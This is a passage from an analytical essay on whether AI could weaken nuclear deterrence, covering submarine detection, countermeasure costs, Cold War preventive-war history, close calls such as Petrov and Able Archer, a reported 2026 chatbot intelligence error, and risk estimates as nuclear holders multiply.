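Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenged the other half of the theory, that weapons will reliably survive. In 2006 they argued that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear arsenal in a first strike, because missiles had become much more accurate and Russia had let its forces decay. In 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, they were taking the argument further.

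No government has launched a disarming strike on a nuclear rival, but this doesn't refute the argument that such a strike could work, because a government may be able to disarm its rival and have no wish to try. The argument does suggest that a country has to keep spending to maintain a secure ability to retaliate. The period of American success against Soviet submarines supports this, and also shows that one side can fall behind for years without the other attacking.

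### Could AI find the weapons?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what an attacker must do more or less at once. It must prevent the enemy from launching on warning (firing when sensors detect an attack, before anything has exploded). It must sink the submarines, find the mobile launchers, destroy the silos and shoot down any remaining missiles. It must also overcome its own leaders' horror of using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that none of these requirements is physically impossible, and that attackers have failed to meet them because doing so is too expensive.

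Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and the sea is noisy. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with other submarines. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that AI might nonetheless produce a "transparent ocean". Software might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and detect patterns that people miss.

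Pimpale makes a more specific proposal for tracking submarines. Radar satellites might detect the slight wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and other satellites could shine pulses of light into the water to find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

Researchers who have studied the physics mostly doubt that new sensors will expose missile submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI that processes recordings from listening devices improved detection, and only gradually. If Sanchez is right, much of Pimpale's satellite network would not be worth building, however cheap it became.

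Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that better sensors help the defender more than the hunter. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines stay closer to home, where their countries' aircraft, ships and mines protect them. Sensors are much easier to install and maintain near your own coast than near someone else's. A hunter also has to detect, identify and track several submarines for a long time, and a decoy can disrupt any of those steps. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

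Others disagree. Researchers at the Australian National University judged that the advantages of missile submarines were likely to disappear within about thirty years (*Will science and technology make the oceans transparent*, 2020). Stupples, who directs research on electronic warfare, also thinks the ocean is becoming transparent. Chen reports a Chinese defence-industry study which found that AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5% (*AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*).

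Even a 5 per cent chance of each submarine surviving might be too high for an attacker. If Belmark had ten submarines at sea, the chance that at least one survived would be 40 per cent, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. But the 40 per cent figure assumes that the submarines' chances are independent, and they may not be. One new detection method might find all ten or none, and Arden would then have a much better chance of sinking the whole fleet.

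Missiles on trucks look more vulnerable. Intelligence agencies have more satellite images than people can study, and AI is good at sorting images. If AI narrowed the search for a truck to a small enough area, an attacker could destroy the whole area with a few warheads, without knowing exactly where the truck was. The defender can hang netting over roads, drive at night, use tunnels and build dummy trucks. In a crisis it could also shoot down satellites, although that might look like the start of a war.

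Pimpale also cites a 2017 finding by Lieber and Press that very accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller explosions and little fallout. He thinks a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order it. Smaller explosions would start fewer fires, so the attacker would have less to fear from smoke, which matters for premise 5.

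### Command and missile defence

An attacker who can't find all of an enemy's weapons might instead block the order to fire them. *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers whether superintelligence could be a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that autonomous weapons might knock out command posts and nuclear weapons unusually fast.

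Lalwani says the American command system has more than 150 parts. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground, and knowing where such a bunker is doesn't help an attacker much if a nuclear weapon can't destroy it. Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible way to attack command systems and the hardest to assess. An attacker can't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and a model of the network is only as accurate as the information its spies have gathered.

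Governments can protect important systems with an air gap, which means keeping them off outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks there is no reliable way around an air gap. That seems right, although attackers can sometimes get past one. The Iranian plant where Stuxnet damaged centrifuges had no internet connection, and the software probably got in on somebody's portable drive. An air gap makes an attack much harder, but it depends on everyone who works at the site.

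Disabling command could also go badly wrong for the attacker. If Arden destroys Belmark's government and communications, the submarine commanders may open their letters or fire on standing orders. Arden would then have nobody to negotiate with, and nobody in Belmark could call off the retaliation.

Finally, the attacker might shoot down whatever the enemy launches. Land-based missiles between the United States and Russia or China take about half an hour and travel at some twenty times the speed of sound. AI could help predict their paths and distinguish warheads from decoys, but decoys are cheap. Winter-Levy puts the cost of a missile defense system now under discussion in the United States at about 3.5 trillion dollars over twenty years. The system might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's.

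A missile defence would be more useful to an attacker after its first strike, when the other side had only a few missiles left. A system that could not stop 500 missiles might well stop five. So being able to find some of the other side's weapons and shoot down some of its missiles could be more dangerous together than either would be alone.

### Are countermeasures cheap?

Fearon argues that AGI could remove the threat of retaliation only by making possible a disarming strike or an almost perfect defence. He expects neither, mainly because the threatened country can respond, often without AGI. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships can't follow. If missile defence became perfect, a government could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities.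 Drug smugglers get large quantities past the police, and Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly out of concern about American missile defence.

Fearon also points to limits that more intelligence would not remove. A general who picks his route by tossing a coin can't be predicted until he gives the order, and nobody can rehearse an attack on a real nuclear arsenal.

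Pimpale replies that deterrence depends on relative costs. If Belmark can build a missile for 1 million dollars and Arden must spend 10 million to stop it, Belmark can always afford to restore its deterrent. But he thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country by automating design, testing and paperwork. If Arden could make an interceptor for 100,000 dollars while Belmark's missile still cost 1 million, Belmark could no longer afford to restore its deterrent.

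This is a good argument against assuming that countermeasures will always be cheap, but the numbers are too favourable to Arden. Going from 10 million dollars to 100,000 is a hundredfold fall, but his forecast of a tenfold fall would only make the two weapons equally expensive. Even a tenfold fall looks hard to achieve. Production and launch make up 31 to 51 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so if AI eliminated every other cost, their products would become about two to three times cheaper. Pimpale expects production costs to fall as well, since they include engineers' salaries and overpriced parts, but they would have to fall a long way to make the products ten times cheaper.

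The comparison might also not apply to Belmark's cheapest countermeasures. Netting and dummy trucks need few engineers, and no interceptor can stop a bomb already in a cellar in Arden's capital. The argument is stronger for Belmark's submarines and silos, which are expensive.

Warning time may matter more than money. Missile defences take years to build, so a rival would normally notice them before they were finished. But the rival would get no such warning if an AI suddenly became much better at finding trucks in existing satellite images. Lalwani says that very rapid AI progress could change her view of deterrence.

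Rendall and colleagues accept that Fearon may be right, but they object to one step in his argument, where he doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that we can't yet conceive of. Something hard to conceive of, they reply, may still be likely. This is a fair objection, and it leaves open whether the threat of retaliation would hold against a true superintelligence. For AI that people can describe in some detail, Fearon's argument is more convincing, especially about forces at sea.

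But some of his countermeasures are riskier than others. A bomb in a foreign cellar could be stolen or go off by accident, and the victim might not know who had put it there. Goldstein and Salib expect a government that feared disarmament to consider giving more people authority to launch, or building a "dead hand" system that fires unless someone regularly tells it not to. They call these steps extraordinarily dangerous. They also suggest that a weak state could threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile at home and bring on nuclear winter. This is close to Kahn's doomsday machine, and the explosion might not cause a nuclear winter, since the smoke in nuclear-winter studies comes mainly from burning cities.

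### The dangerous middle

Mutual destruction does not follow naturally when both sides know for certain whether retaliation is possible. If both know that each can retaliate, neither has much reason to attack, and a lasting balance is likely. If both know that Arden can disarm Belmark, Belmark will probably give in. Goldstein and Salib imagine the only remaining nuclear power annexing territory or demanding tribute. Weisiger doubts that even a nuclear monopoly would get a country its way in everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons.

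Mutual destruction is most likely when retaliation is possible but one side thinks it can prevent it. In the last section's basic stag hunt, striking first became the better choice once the chance of an enemy attack passed 17 per cent if there was no retaliation, or 91 per cent if retaliation was certain. A 1 per cent chance of retaliation raises the threshold to 23 per cent, a 5 per cent chance raises it to 41 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance raises it to 84 per cent.

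Now suppose Arden's president, in a crisis, thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that Belmark will attack. Her advisers tell her that if she strikes first, the chance of retaliation is only 5 per cent, so she strikes. If they are right, Arden will probably win and only Belmark will be ruined. If the true chance is 50 per cent, both countries are as likely as not to be destroyed, and she would have waited if she had known.

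Her advisers could easily be this wrong. Suppose the attack requires a thousand things to go right, independently of one another. If each has a 99.99 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 90 per cent chance, but if each has a 99.9 per cent chance, that falls to about 37 per cent. Without a realistic test, nobody could tell these cases apart with much confidence. AI might make the error worse by giving the president a precise estimate and a persuasive explanation. Lalwani doubts that a president would unquestioningly accept an AI's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, but that caution might not last if the system had been right about everything else for several years.

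Belmark's fear is also dangerous. If its leaders think Arden will soon be able to disarm them, they may adopt a policy of launching on warning. A false warning could then start a war, and the more they fear losing their weapons, the less time they will allow for checking it. Arden will notice the new policy and become more afraid itself.

People who disagree about the technology largely agree that leaders' fears and beliefs about it could make war more likely. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a severe crisis. Miles Brundage, in the same Perry World House volume, writes that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike if it thought a rival was close to AI that could instantly neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues say that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack. Weisiger expects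 military AI to destabilise politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it, but leaders hear such claims constantly, which makes his view less reassuring. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, Horowitz likewise treats both technological progress and beliefs about it as causes of the risks governments take.

Which countermeasure Belmark chooses therefore matters as much as what it costs. More submarines, more decoys and better-protected communications allow its leaders to wait, because they could still retaliate later. Launching on warning and building a dead hand may be cheaper and quicker, but they make it more likely that a war starts by mistake.

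Belmark also has to convince Arden that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, without revealing how it hides them. It could let Arden count its submarines in port and watch a missile test, then keep their routes secret once they sail. Arden might still wrongly believe that its AI had worked out the routes, and Belmark could not correct the mistake without showing where the submarines were.

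## What the nuclear record shows

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. If it had used those years to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, premise 1 would have been false, because only one of the two rivals would have had the weapon. The United States offered the Baruch Plan but did not try to force the Soviet Union to accept it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The American lead remained enormous for several years after that. Premise 3 implies that a government in this position would have been tempted to attack while it could.

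### Who wanted a preventive war

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes American officers who were tempted to strike first. They assumed that the next war would be total and that no defence could stop every bomber, so they thought the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the air war against Japan, argued that an enemy who builds a force meant to destroy you has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force first would count as defence. By the Arden test, Anderson was describing a preventive attack but justifying it as a preemptive one.

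The idea of preventive war reached President Truman. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reported that the United States must be ready to take "offensive measures" before an enemy could do it much damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, bracketed these paragraphs for Truman's careful consideration and told him the decision was political and his to make. The defence secretary added a letter about making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack, although retaliation normally follows an attack. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", and preventive war never became official policy.

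The calls for war became more public after the Soviet test. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Time's *Background For War* (1950) quoted Anderson as saying that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The Air Force removed him from his post.

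John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, put it more bluntly: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" American Heritage's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) dates the remark to 1950, though it is best known from Life magazine's 1957 obituary of him. Von Neumann seems to have thought that war with the Soviet Union was only a matter of time. If war is certain, waiting only lets the enemy build more bombs. But he was wrong to be certain, since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without fighting that war.

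In a book on the period, which Blackwell reviews in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the political scientist George Quester counts Winston Churchill, several American generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among the advocates of preventive war. *Russell and Preventive War* stresses, however, that Russell's proposal was conditional. Quester found few people who argued for such a war in public.

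Historians disagree about how serious the interest in preventive war was. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, claims that nobody seriously contemplated it during the American nuclear monopoly. Gentile's evidence makes that hard to accept, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg also thinks the impulse to preventive war was stronger than many scholars allow, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF round table on his work. Still, generals can discuss an idea for years without a president coming close to acting on it, and nobody has shown that Truman came close.

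### Why the United States held back

According to the historian David Rosenberg, the United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs received the Harmon Report, which estimated the effects of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile's summary of the report, the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the Soviet people and make them more willing to fight.

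The Soviet army could meanwhile have marched into Western Europe. Stalin had cut it from 12 million men in 1945 to a little over 3 million in 1947, according to *Sword and Shield*, but the United States then had only about 1.5 million. American planners saw atomic air power as the way to make up for this weakness on the ground, according to *The Early War Plans* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. So the bomb gave the United States less of an overall advantage than it seemed to.

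By 1950 the Soviet Union also had atomic bombs. Time guessed it had between 10 and 60, hidden where Anderson's bombers could hardly find them. It added that if Soviet leaders lost their industrial cities, they could move into the capitals of Western Europe. The United States would then have to bomb those capitals, invade, or let the Soviets stay. Time concluded that preventive war would be a military blunder "of tragic proportions".

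Officials reasoned in much the same way. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, considered war as one of four courses of action. It judged that atomic bombing alone would not make the Kremlin surrender or keep Soviet forces from taking most of Eurasia. It also expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant, and still more people in Western Europe to doubt that the war was just. Those reactions, it argued, would make it hard to build a decent international order afterwards. The paper therefore rejected preventive war, but it allowed preemption, meaning a strike against an enemy attack that was already under way or about to begin.

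The United States showed this restraint even though the National Security Council relied on estimates that the Soviet stockpile would grow from 10–20 bombs in mid-1950 to 200 by mid-1954. The paper warned of disaster around that date if nothing changed. This looks like the problem Arden faced with Belmark's shield, but the United States had an alternative to fighting while it was ahead. Its economy was nearly four times as large as the Soviet one, so it could build up its forces and those of its allies, which gave it much less reason to attack than a power that could not reverse its decline.

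*Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly. Quester similarly argues that a liberal democracy could not begin a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The report also suggests other reasons. For example, some officials hoped to control the world's uranium, and the diplomat George Kennan argued that Stalin was less reckless than Hitler.

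Americans seem to have objected to starting an atomic war much more than to fighting one. The United States had already burned Tokyo and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and its plans for a war begun by the Soviets opened with atomic attacks on built-up areas.

We can distinguish between the explanations by looking at what happened once bombs were no longer scarce. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand, perhaps ten times as many as the Soviet Union. According to Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent*, a committee under the retired general James Doolittle proposed giving the Soviets two years to come to terms on nuclear weapons or be attacked. President Eisenhower quickly rejected the idea. A Joint Chiefs study group raised it again in 1954, but by the end of that year official policy explicitly ruled out preventive war.

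So a shortage of bombs cannot be the whole explanation. But the Soviet ability to retaliate was growing too, and moral and practical objections both favored restraint throughout the period, so their effects cannot be separated. *Historical Trends on Preemption* raises the question of what Hitler or Stalin would have done with a nuclear monopoly. A single case involving one democracy cannot answer that. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), an essay on nuclear weapons and American strategy, urges scholars to be humble about this kind of history, where it is hard even to tell research from advocacy.

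The case counts against any version of premise 3 in which a shrinking lead is enough to make a government attack. It also shows that a government with a large lead may not use it to rule. *NSC 68* states that the United States was not prepared even to threaten an atomic attack in order to force agreements on Moscow. But the American lead was never a decisive strategic advantage, because the Soviet army could have taken Europe in reply. The case is therefore weak evidence about an actor who could win while losing almost nothing. Only the moral objection and doubts about the aftermath would hold that actor back.

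Quester doubted that attacking the Soviet Union to preserve the American nuclear monopoly would have permanently solved the problem of nuclear weapons. The physics was widely known, and a defeated Soviet Union would have had strong reasons to try again in secret. To prevent that, the United States would have had to inspect or occupy an enormous country indefinitely, perhaps while also feeding a ruined Europe.

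### Strikes on newcomers

The question came up again when China was close to building a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed the episode from declassified files, found that President Kennedy took the prospect very seriously. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev, who was not interested in joint action. A State Department study then concluded that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power very little, and that an attack would probably only delay them. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its bomb a month later.

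In 1969 the Soviet Union considered an attack on China. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear plants. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough that most of them left Beijing in October. The Soviet Union never struck the plants, and its hints may have been meant mainly to frighten China into border talks, which began that month.

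China by then had a few dozen warheads and few ways to deliver them. The Soviet Union could probably, but not certainly, have destroyed most of the warheads, and it would then have faced a land war against the world's most populous country. The case therefore fits the last section's argument that retaliation need not be certain to deter, but it does not prove that argument, because Soviet leaders also had to consider the American reaction, and we do not know how close they came to a decision.

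Governments have been more willing to attack rivals that did not yet have nuclear weapons. In June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria. Israel said nothing about the attack for over ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to respond.

Iran was a harder target because it had several nuclear sites, one of them under a mountain. Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American bombers struck three nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire. International inspectors had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and after the attacks they could not verify where it was. By early March 2026 American carrier aircraft were flying in Operation Epic Fury, a new attack on Iran,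 according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

These attacks support premise 2, since the attackers did not trust any promise about what the target would do later. They also support the part of premise 3 about preventive motives. But every target was a state that could not reply with nuclear weapons, and the two nuclear-armed governments that considered striking China's programme did not attack it. The prospect of retaliation seems to restrain preventive motives. The most dangerous time for a newcomer is therefore just before it has a usable weapon, which gives it a reason to hide its work and hurry.

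It is less clear that such attacks work. Before the 1981 attack, Iraq had been relying on a reactor that inspectors visited. Afterwards it began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack made Iraq's leaders more determined to get a bomb. The Syrian strike looks more successful, as no one has found a second reactor. An attacker who wanted to prevent rivals from ever emerging might have to keep attacking, as the United States and Israel have found with Iran.

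### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Many of President Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the sites, but according to History News Network, the group came to favor a blockade. The president's brother Robert was among those who compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, so the moral objection of 1950 still had supporters.

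The advisers did not know how dangerous an attack would have been. Besides the missiles that could reach American cities, Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. An American invasion force might have faced these weapons. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, learned about the warheads only thirty years later. Premise 5 was true in Cuba, but the Americans did not fully realise it, and some recommended an attack in the hope of a fairly clean victory.

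The most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis was probably 27 October 1962. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 aircraft without permission from Moscow. The Americans had planned to bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait. The same day, American ships dropped small signalling charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were exhausted and had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo, thinking that war might have started, and a senior officer named Vasily Arkhipov helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain gave such an order, and no written record settles the matter.

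The crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey. Two governments that deeply distrusted each other reached a settlement within two weeks, which counts against premise 2. But the deal had an unusual advantage, because each side could watch the other dismantle missiles within months. Only Castro had to trust a promise about the distant future, Kennedy's pledge not to invade.

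People who were there disagreed about the danger. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later judged that the risk had been small, though still much too large for comfort. He thought both leaders were determined to avoid nuclear war. The U-2 and submarine incidents are the best reasons to think he was too optimistic, because they show that neither leader had complete control of events.

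### Two alarms in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the system, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had in fact misread sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

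Journalists probably exaggerate when they call Petrov the man who saved the world, since he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors would also have wanted confirmation from radar. But he shortened the alarm at a very bad time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the leadership was elderly and suspicious. Perimeter, which might have made it easier for them to wait, did not enter service until 1985.

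In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in a secret report, released in 2015, that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board credited Leonard Perroots, an American general in Germany, with a lucky decision not to raise the alert level of his own forces when he noticed the Soviet alert. He did not know how worried the Soviets were.

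The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Drawing on archives in Eastern Europe, he argues that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack in November 1983 and that their intelligence services could tell the exercise from real preparations. This seems a good reason to think a Soviet first strike was unlikely that week. It is weaker evidence that the situation would have stayed calm if Perroots had responded with an alert of his own, which the Soviets would have had to interpret.

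The dispute matters for premise 3, because Able Archer is the standard example of reciprocal fear. If Miles is right, the two sides understood each other better than Schelling's man and burglar did. Petrov's alarm bears more on premise 4, because it came from a machine fault that could have happened in a year when nobody wanted war.

The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* takes the sceptical view further, suggesting that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis and that the danger has fallen enormously. That was a reasonable reading of the decades after the Cold War, but the essay is over ten years old, and Russia has since invaded Ukraine while making nuclear threats.

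### The Chinese ship

Errors can also begin with a false report about something other than missiles. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an incident in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated through the American military, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

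Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays CNN's account that an analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, and officers treated it like any other. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the mistake, which one source said had "almost started a war".

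CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not find out what the cargo really was or which chatbot the analyst had used. The command and the Pentagon did not respond to questions. The outline is believable, but nobody outside the government can check how close the boarding party came to leaving. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, which carries more of CNN's story, adds that one source had seen similar errors in the intelligence agencies. Several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust these tools too much.

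In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, but many steps lie between the two. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that boarding the ship would lead to shooting between the two navies, a one in ten chance that the shooting would grow into a war, and a one in ten chance that the war would become nuclear. The incident would then have carried a one in a thousand risk of nuclear war. These numbers are invented, and even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But ten such incidents a year would add up to a yearly risk of about 1 per cent, so they are worth preventing even if each is very unlikely to end in disaster.

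The incident supports the idea that a war can start by error without anyone having a reason to strike first. It also shows how a chatbot's guess can lose the warning that it is a guess. The claim looked like ordinary intelligence by the time it reached the operation's planners, so they had no reason to be more careful with it than usual. People caught the mistake this time. If every report had to state whether AI helped produce it, planners would at least know when to look harder.

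### Seventy-seven years without nuclear war

At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and nuclear-armed countries have never fought a nuclear war with each other. If the chance of such a war is r each year, and the years are independent, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − r)⁷⁷.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years at the same risk |
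|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 0.25% | 82% | 22% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The long period without a nuclear war rules out only high levels of risk. A yearly risk of 5 per cent is hard to believe after so long, and 3 per cent is doubtful. But if the risk were 1 per cent a year, there would have been about an even chance of avoiding nuclear war until now, and a nuclear war in the next century would be more likely than not.

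Suppose yearly risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of 77 peaceful years was 46 per cent under the higher risk and 93 per cent under the lower, so the odds are now two to one in favour of the lower risk. That is a rather small change of opinion for 77 years of evidence, and it still leaves a one in three chance that the yearly risk is 1 per cent.

The yearly risk has surely not been constant. If the chance of nuclear war was 35 per cent in 1962, close to the low end of Kennedy's range, and 0.2 per cent in each of the other 76 years, the chance of avoiding it in all 77 years would be 56 per cent. So the record is compatible with long periods of safety interrupted by one or two very dangerous weeks. In that case, the average matters less than how often such weeks occur and how leaders handle them. The early years may also be a poor guide to the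 present, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs in 1950.

The peace so far neither refutes nor supports premise 4. We would expect seventy-seven years of peace if the risk was tiny, but we can't infer from it whether that risk is now rising or falling.

### Who is left to look back?

The record may also be misleading because of survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be seen. For example, the damage on planes that return from combat doesn't show which hits brought other planes down. Similarly, people who study the history of nuclear weapons mostly live in worlds where no great nuclear war has happened.

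Suppose a thousand worlds all start in 1949 with a 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war. After 77 years, 461 of them have had no nuclear war. If war leaves each of the other 539 with a tenth as many historians, almost 90 per cent of all historians will live in worlds that have had no nuclear war. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, 99 per cent will. A historian can therefore hardly tell from her own world's peace whether the yearly risk was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

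Philosophers disagree about this correction. Some think the historian should also count her own existence as evidence. Since there are about twice as many historians in peaceful worlds if the risk is 0.1 per cent, doing so restores the original odds of two to one. The size of the bias also depends on how many people a war would kill. If most of humanity survived, as seems likely after a small nuclear war, many historians would be left to record it and the bias would be slight.

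Close calls partly get around the problem, because survivors can study them. If the risk had been very high, we would expect to find many occasions when only luck prevented a war. There are several candidates, but as the disputes over B-59 and Able Archer show, it is difficult to tell how many were really close. Survivorship bias affects these cases too. Petrov and Arkhipov are weaker evidence than they seem that someone sensible will be on duty, because we would not be reading about an officer who got it wrong.

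### What experts expect

Forecasters combine the historical record with their views about present politics and weapons, so their estimates may be better than the table alone. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar surveyed arms control specialists, who on average put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at about 29 per cent. No attack occurred, but that doesn't show the specialists were wrong, since their average estimate made that the more likely outcome.

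In a more careful survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.25 per cent and 0.05 per cent a year.

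Other surveys seem much more alarming. In one that the Atlantic Council published in early 2025, nearly half of the respondents expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. But that would include a single small weapon fired at a battlefield, which a government might use without destroying itself or anyone else. Respondents also said only whether they expected nuclear use, not how probable they thought it was.

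The experts' estimate of the yearly risk is about five times the superforecasters', and we can't tell from the historical record which group is right, because 77 years without a war on that scale would be unsurprising at either rate. Such a war would become more likely than not after about 280 years if the risk stayed at the experts' level, and after more than 1,400 years if it stayed at the superforecasters'.

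## More than two holders

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates are for a world with nine nuclear-armed states. Advanced AI might give many more actors comparable weapons. Suppose each holder has an independent 0.1 per cent chance a year of starting a catastrophe through malice, fear or error. With two holders, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. With nine holders, it is 36 per cent. With 1,000 holders, it is 63 per cent in a single year.

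Each of 1,000 holders would have to be 500 times safer, with one chance in 500,000 a year of starting a catastrophe, to bring the 50-year risk back down to 10 per cent. Nobody could check that a government or company was that reliable.

But the chances are probably not independent. The holders might all be strongly reluctant to use their weapons, or none of them might be. Suppose these two cases are equally likely, and each holder's yearly risk is 0.01 per cent in the first and 0.19 per cent in the second. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance that 1,000 holders cause a catastrophe in the first year falls from 63 to 47 per cent. If they got through that year, the chance that they were the reluctant kind would be 86 per cent. With nine holders, the same assumption lowers the 50-year risk only from 36 to 31 per cent.

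More holders can also make war more likely. Two holders form one pair that might go to war, nine form 36 pairs, and 1,000 form almost half a million. If every pair had a 0.1 per cent chance of war each year, nine holders would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one war in 50 years. That estimate is too high, because most pairs, such as Britain and France, have no serious quarrel. But a war between two holders can start a chain reaction by drawing in others. Suppose a third country, Corland, sees Arden fire most of its missiles at Belmark. Corland might decide that it will never have a better chance to disarm Arden.

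Extra holders also make it harder to know who attacked. If only Arden and Belmark have nuclear weapons, and a bomb reaches Belmark in a shipping container, Belmark knows Arden sent it. With nine holders, Belmark has eight suspects, and one of them may have sent the bomb to make Belmark attack another. Cold War strategists called a war started this way a catalytic war.

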